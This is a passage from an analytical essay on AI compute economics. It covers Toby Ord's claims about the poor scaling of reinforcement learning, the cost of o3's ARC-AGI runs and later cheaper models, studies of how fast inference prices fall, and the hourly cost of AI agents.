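If RL scales so poorly, its rapid gains need an explanation, and Ord finds it in the small amounts that developers started from. Suppose pre-training costs 1 unit of compute and every tenfold increase in RL saves users the same two-thirds of their tokens:

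| RL compute | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09x |
| 0.1 to 1 | 1.1 to 2 | 1.8x |
| 1 to 10 | 2 to 11 | 5.5x |
| 10 to 100 | 11 to 101 | 9.2x |

The first step requires 9% more training compute and is clearly worthwhile for a company with many users. The third brings the same benefit but multiplies training compute by more than five. Ord thought in late 2025 that the leading companies were close to that point. A chart from xAI's launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that its RL already used about as much compute as its pre-training.

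Josh You of Epoch AI had forecast such a limit in May 2025. The tenfold increase from o1 to o3 took four months, and he reasoned that if developers kept up that pace, RL would reach the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps within a year. It could then grow only as fast as total training compute, about fourfold a year. It was uncertain how much compute RL already used, even at DeepSeek, which had disclosed more than most developers. Josh You cites an estimate that RL for DeepSeek-R1 took about 20% as much compute as pre-training, while Khatri and colleagues put the figure at 3.75% for the related R1-Zero.

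Grok 4 appeared to reach parity two months after the forecast. The coding company Cursor went further on a smaller scale. Digital Applied reports that Cursor used 20 times as much RL for its model Composer 1.5 as for Composer 1, on the same base model, and that this later training took more compute than the base model's pre-training. By May 2026, Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute, according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026). If all of that were RL, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by almost nine. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute.

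This fits the arithmetic, but Cursor didn't train its own base models and is a poor guide to the companies with the largest training runs, which rarely publish how they divide their compute. OpenAI's mathematics results of October 2026 give no sign of the slowdown in reasoning progress that You also thought might come once RL reached the limit. Without the training budgets, outsiders can't tell whether RL compute kept growing quickly or whether better methods and data made up for slower growth.

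### The price of another generation

Ord also estimates how much RL it would take to match the improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each of the early GPT generations used about 100 times as much pre-training compute as the last. He cites two older estimates, one from work on board games and one from Epoch AI, that matching a hundredfold increase in training compute takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. Since RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference compute for the same gain, it would take 1,000,000 times as much RL. Ord calculates that scaling up from Grok 4 by that much would take five new data centres for every chip that xAI used and five years of the world's electricity.

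A newer estimate of the exchange rate is more favourable. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) groups published benchmark results by the models' training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while models trained with ten times as many operations needed 111,300. The essay gives the rate as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or 25x, but these token counts differ by a factor of only 14.

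At an exchange rate of 14x, a hundredfold increase in training compute gives the same gain as about 200 times as much inference compute or, by Ord's rule, about 40,000 times as much RL compute instead of 1,000,000. If total training compute grows fourfold a year and RL makes up most of it, the wait for that much RL compute falls from about ten years to a little under eight. The conclusion that RL alone won't soon deliver another such jump therefore holds despite a large change in the exchange rate, though it still depends on RL's slope staying at half that of inference compute.

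No single rate holds for all tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compares two OpenAI models released on the same day, one trained with nine times as much compute as the other. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on a test of scientific programming, but the smaller one gained more on tau2-bench, a test of agents that use tools.

### More time or more intelligence

Ord concludes that inference compute improves results by giving a model more time, without making it more intelligent. In October 2025 he wrote that developers "may have lost" the ability to turn more compute into intelligence, and he expected perhaps one more jump from cheap RL. The November paper is milder, saying that developers "may be losing" that ability and that there could be another jump or two.

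His own check on o3 shows that newer models also do more with the same number of tokens. If o3 matches o1 with a third of the tokens, it should score about 14 points higher at equal length, judging by the slope of o1's inference chart. Ruiloba Portilla finds similar gains across the industry. In successive half-years, the ten best models at each token budget scored higher. But every period's curve still flattened as the budget grew, and the gain per extra token showed no consistent trend across periods.

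According to Epoch AI, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score that December. Part of the drop may be because GPT-5.2 is a larger model that does more computation per token. Epoch AI also notes that models are rapidly getting better at problems they must solve in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. This is direct evidence that models don't improve only by taking longer. But RL doesn't seem to be the cause of this improvement, which is consistent with Ord's low estimate of what RL adds at a fixed length.

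Developers may also be able to make the gains from longer thinking last by letting a model think for a long time, keeping its best solutions, and training the next model to reach them in fewer steps. The extra inference compute is then needed only once, for training. Ruiloba Portilla credits Ord with describing this loop and finds that the conditions for it are in place, since models are becoming smaller and cheaper to run, but has no direct evidence that companies have made it work.

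Rising token use is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a model may use more tokens because it has taken on a bigger task, just as a person would need more hours. On this view, extra inference compute explains an improvement only if the model's cost rises relative to what a person would charge for the same task. The essay suggests that most progress in 2025 probably did not depend on such a rise, but it illustrates the point with invented data. The objection also does little to weaken Ord's analysis of Sonnet 3.7, because the questions there stayed the same while the chains of thought grew up to thirtyfold.

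## What hard answers cost: o3's ARC-AGI runs and later prices

The best-known example of expensive inference is ARC Prize's December 2024 test of o3, for which OpenAI provided early access to the model. Ord used the result to forecast how long such performance would stay unaffordable, and that forecast can now be checked against later models.

### The puzzles and the two runs

François Chollet, an AI researcher, published the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system copes with problems unlike any it has seen before. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) explains that each puzzle shows three to five pairs of small coloured grids. One hidden rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, for example by reflecting a shape across a line. The solver has two tries to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and an answer with a single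 wrong cell counts as a failure. Paid online workers solve an average of 77% of the puzzles in one public set.

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI for years. GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). On 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps unpublished, the o3 preview scored 75.7% with 6 samples (separate attempts) per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024.

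The small run used 33.5 million tokens and the large one 5.7 billion. Both averaged about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the large run made more attempts, not longer ones. It scored about 12 points higher with 170 times as many tokens, a gain of roughly 5 points per tenfold increase. o1 gained at about the same rate on the AIME from voting over repeated answers.

### The price of the large run

ARC Prize had to estimate the cost in dollars, because OpenAI had not yet set a price for o3. The large run used 57 million tokens per puzzle, and the estimate depends on whose token price one applies:

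| Price taken from | Price per million tokens | Small run, per puzzle | Large run, per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| o1-pro | about $600 | $201 | $34,200 |
| o3-pro | $80 | $27 | $4,560 |
| Released o3 | $8 | $2.70 | $456 |

The early estimate of about $3,000, which Ord used, fits o1's price. In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, a more expensive version of o1, which raised the estimate above $30,000. ARC Prize now uses o3-pro's price. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) lists the released o3 at $8, but that is a different model from the preview.

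None of these figures is what the run cost OpenAI. All four rows cover the same computation, yet the highest estimate is 75 times the lowest. Any claim about how far costs have fallen since o3 therefore depends heavily on the price it starts from.

### Chollet's reading and Ord's

Chollet considered o3 a real advance and argued that more compute alone would not have got GPT-4 to these scores. In his account, earlier language models store a vast number of small procedures and retrieve whichever one fits the prompt, which fails when a problem calls for a new combination. He thought o3 could build new combinations while it worked, by searching through possible chains of thought, presumably with a second model to score them. He didn't think o3 matched human intelligence, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He noted that a person would solve a puzzle for about $5, but he expected o3's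 costs to fall quickly.

The small run supports him. With six attempts per puzzle, o3 scored 70 points higher than GPT-4o, and increasing the attempts to 1,024 added only 12 more points.

In his essay for Forethought, Ord argued that people were reading too much into o3's improvement on o1's 32%, because nobody had tested the two models at the same cost. Even the small o3 run used more than ten times as much inference compute as o1's cheapest run, and the large one used more than a thousand times as much. He suspected that o3 would also score higher at equal cost, but considered the published data weak evidence for this. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75% of the public training puzzles, which presumably raised its score by an unknown amount.

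The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 allows a somewhat fairer comparison. OpenAI hadn't trained this version directly on the puzzles, and it couldn't use as much inference compute as the preview. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. At high effort, the model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 puzzles. It got 82% of those right, but answers to the easier puzzles tended to come back first.

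OpenAI had also changed the model and tuned it for chat, so the fall from 75.7% to 53% doesn't show how much the ARC training helped. The released o3's 53% is still well above o1's best score. On ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, it cost $2.52 per puzzle at medium effort, so it probably needed far less than the preview's budget to beat o1.

### Ord's five-year forecast

In January 2025 Ord compared the $3,000 o3 cost per puzzle with the $3 an untrained person would charge. To estimate how long this thousandfold gap would last, he used two figures from Epoch AI. Better algorithms were cutting the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year, and compute was getting about 1.4 times cheaper a year. Together they reduce costs about fourfold a year, or 1,024-fold over five years. His best guess was that AI would beat o3's 88% at human cost in less than six years.

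It took a little over one:

| Solver | Date | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | December 2024 | 75.7% | $27 |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | December 2024 | 87.5% | $4,560 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early 2026 | 93.0% | $1.88 |
| Paid person | | 77% on average (public set) | $3 to $5 |

Ord's forecast of "less than six years" was literally correct, but he had insisted that the wait would be years. His inputs have held up well. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that chip performance per dollar grows 1.49x a year, and a later price study, discussed below, also attributes about 3x a year to algorithms. With those numbers, the forecast would still have been about four and a half years.

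The starting point explains much more of the error. Vahdati and colleagues attribute most of the fall in price from o3 to GPT-5.2 Pro to less parallel sampling. Making 1,024 attempts was a very expensive way to gain 12 points, and it became unnecessary once a better model could gain them without it. Because o3's score rose so slowly as it used more tokens, a model that scores 12 points higher with the same number of tokens cuts the cost of reaching that score by a factor of 170. Measured from the six-attempt run instead, the price fell from $27 to $1.88 in about fourteen months, or roughly 10x a year, while the score rose by 17 points.

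Developers may also have trained their models for this kind of puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues can't distinguish the effects of better reasoning from those of such training, or of puzzles leaking into the training data. Specialised methods can score well on these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model, a network with only 7 million parameters, reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1, slightly more than the released o3 at low effort.

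But scores also rose on ARC-AGI-2, from below 3% for the released o3 in April 2025 to 84.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think by early 2026, at $13.62 per puzzle. Memorising the older puzzles can't explain that rise, although developers could train for the format both sets share. ARC alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast reasoning in general is getting cheaper.

### How fast the same score gets cheaper

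*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how fast the cost of reaching a given score fell on three benchmarks. The paper calculates cost as the number of tokens a model used times archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025, and it leaves out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7x a year on contest mathematics. On software repairs the central estimate was 4.7x a year, but with 13 data points the range was wide enough to include no fall at all.

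The researchers used open-weight models to estimate how much of the decline was due to algorithms. Any company can host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. The cost of reaching a given score with open-weight models fell about 4.6x a year, or about 3x after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. This estimate applies only to the best-value models. Across all open models, the cost of a given GPQA score fell just 1.2x a year, which is less than the improvement in hardware.

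The same study found that the cost of running the best available model rose by between 3x and 18x a year. Ord's argument is mostly about this rising cost. Epoch AI's reply is about the cost of matching last year's best score, which has fallen sharply.

Epoch AI also estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini with far fewer tokens, but each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Prices fall partly because of distillation, in which developers train a small model to imitate the reasoning of a larger one. Epoch AI cautions that distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle elsewhere, so prices may be falling more slowly for the same ability outside benchmarks.

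*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), another Epoch AI study, gives the highest of the recent estimates. It tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, and finds that this price has fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in under 18 months. That 725-fold drop is much larger than the typical one, since a 13-fold annual decline amounts to about 47-fold over 18 months.

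The price decline also slows over time. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that prices fall at a rate of 75x a year when a model first reaches a given score, and 4.7x a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. A forecast that applies the average rate to a new record, as Ord's did, will therefore tend to underestimate how quickly the price falls at first.

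### Why list prices mislead

List prices are per token, so they don't show what a finished task will cost. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that prices fell by 9x to 900x a year, but it measured the price per token and so missed the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues in which the model with the lower list price cost more to run in about a third of 336 comparisons.

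Economists' usual methods give even slower price declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) collected prices for 3,208 models and found that the price of an unchanged model fell by only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, the price roughly halved each year. The price per completed task stopped falling because token use grew faster than token prices fell. Zhu's quality-adjusted rate is probably so far below Roodman's because it covers the whole market, while Roodman follows only the cheapest model at each score.

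Zhu's index is also very sensitive to the choice of benchmarks. Leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it moved the index by two-thirds of the measured yearly fall.

### The hourly cost of agents

Costs are harder to compare for agents because newer agents take on longer tasks. METR measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a person. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) calculates an agent's hourly cost by dividing the cost of a task at its time horizon by the time a person would need. If a task that would take a person two hours costs $20 for the agent to complete, the hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

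Ord used a METR chart of time horizon against spending to find each agent's "sweet spot", where the hourly cost is lowest, and its "saturation point", where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. At their sweet spots, the agents cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Costs were much higher near saturation. Grok 4's rose from $0.40 to $13 an hour, and o3's reached $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, or about $525 for an attempt that fails half the time.

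Agents with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord called this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, which would mean that METR's trend is outpacing what users can afford. He warned that he had data on only a few models and that METR had estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from o1's prices. If METR priced o3's tokens at $60 per million, using the later price of $8 would cut o3's hourly cost from $350 to about $47, well below the human rate.

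Ryan Greenblatt replied in the Redwood Research essay that the important measure is an agent's cost as a share of human cost. Suppose one agent costs $6 to run on a task for which a person would charge $120, and its successor costs $24 on a task for which a person would charge $480. The agent's cost has quadrupled, but its share of human cost is still 5%. Greenblatt expects better agents to handle longer tasks at roughly the same share before returns diminish. He allows for exceptions, such as the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad results, which he thinks probably depended on spending much more relative to human cost.

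Ord's hourly cost is nearly the same measure. Dividing it by the engineer's $120 an hour gives the ratio of o3's cost to a human's, which is about a third at o3's sweet spot and nearly three at its full horizon. The two men therefore disagree mainly about whether this ratio is rising.

Replying in the comments under the Redwood Research essay, Ord agreed that there seem to be two kinds of inference scaling, one of them harmless, but doubted that Greenblatt had distinguished them correctly. At low budgets, METR's data looked even better than Greenblatt had assumed. Some agents' horizons grew as about the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget made the horizon about 32 times longer. But newer models were not cheaper at every task length, and hourly costs at the sweet spots and saturation points could still rise from one model to the next.

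Greenblatt then pointed out that METR's curves show what an agent has achieved if someone stops it early, not what it could do if it planned for a small budget. An agent that gives its answer only at the end, as GPT-5 often did, scores far below what it could achieve at low budgets. Ord accepted this. His sweet spots and saturation points both come from these curves, so they are weak evidence that agents are becoming less affordable.

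### GPT-6 Astra and the cost of thinking too little

More thinking per step can also make a long task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player has to discover both the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort. In the standard setup, the model carries only its own written notes from one move to the next. The second setup also preserves its hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations:

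| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

In the standard setup, maximum effort cost about half as much as no reasoning and scored 27 points more. This is probably because every move uses tokens, so a model that works out the rules early saves money by making fewer moves. Low effort was an exception, scoring lower than no reasoning. In the second setup, the cost fell with each increase in effort.

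Preserving the model's reasoning helped more than extra effort did. Even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the second setup, and this cost less than running it at maximum effort in the standard setup. A chart of score against effort on a log scale would miss this saving, because the higher score came from keeping reasoning the model had already done.

Human testers were still cheaper than Astra. ARC Prize paid them about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. Vahdati and colleagues put the planned benchmark at more than 150 games, and Astra's test set is only part of it. Even if that set contained 150 games, Astra's cheapest run would have cost about $116 per game.
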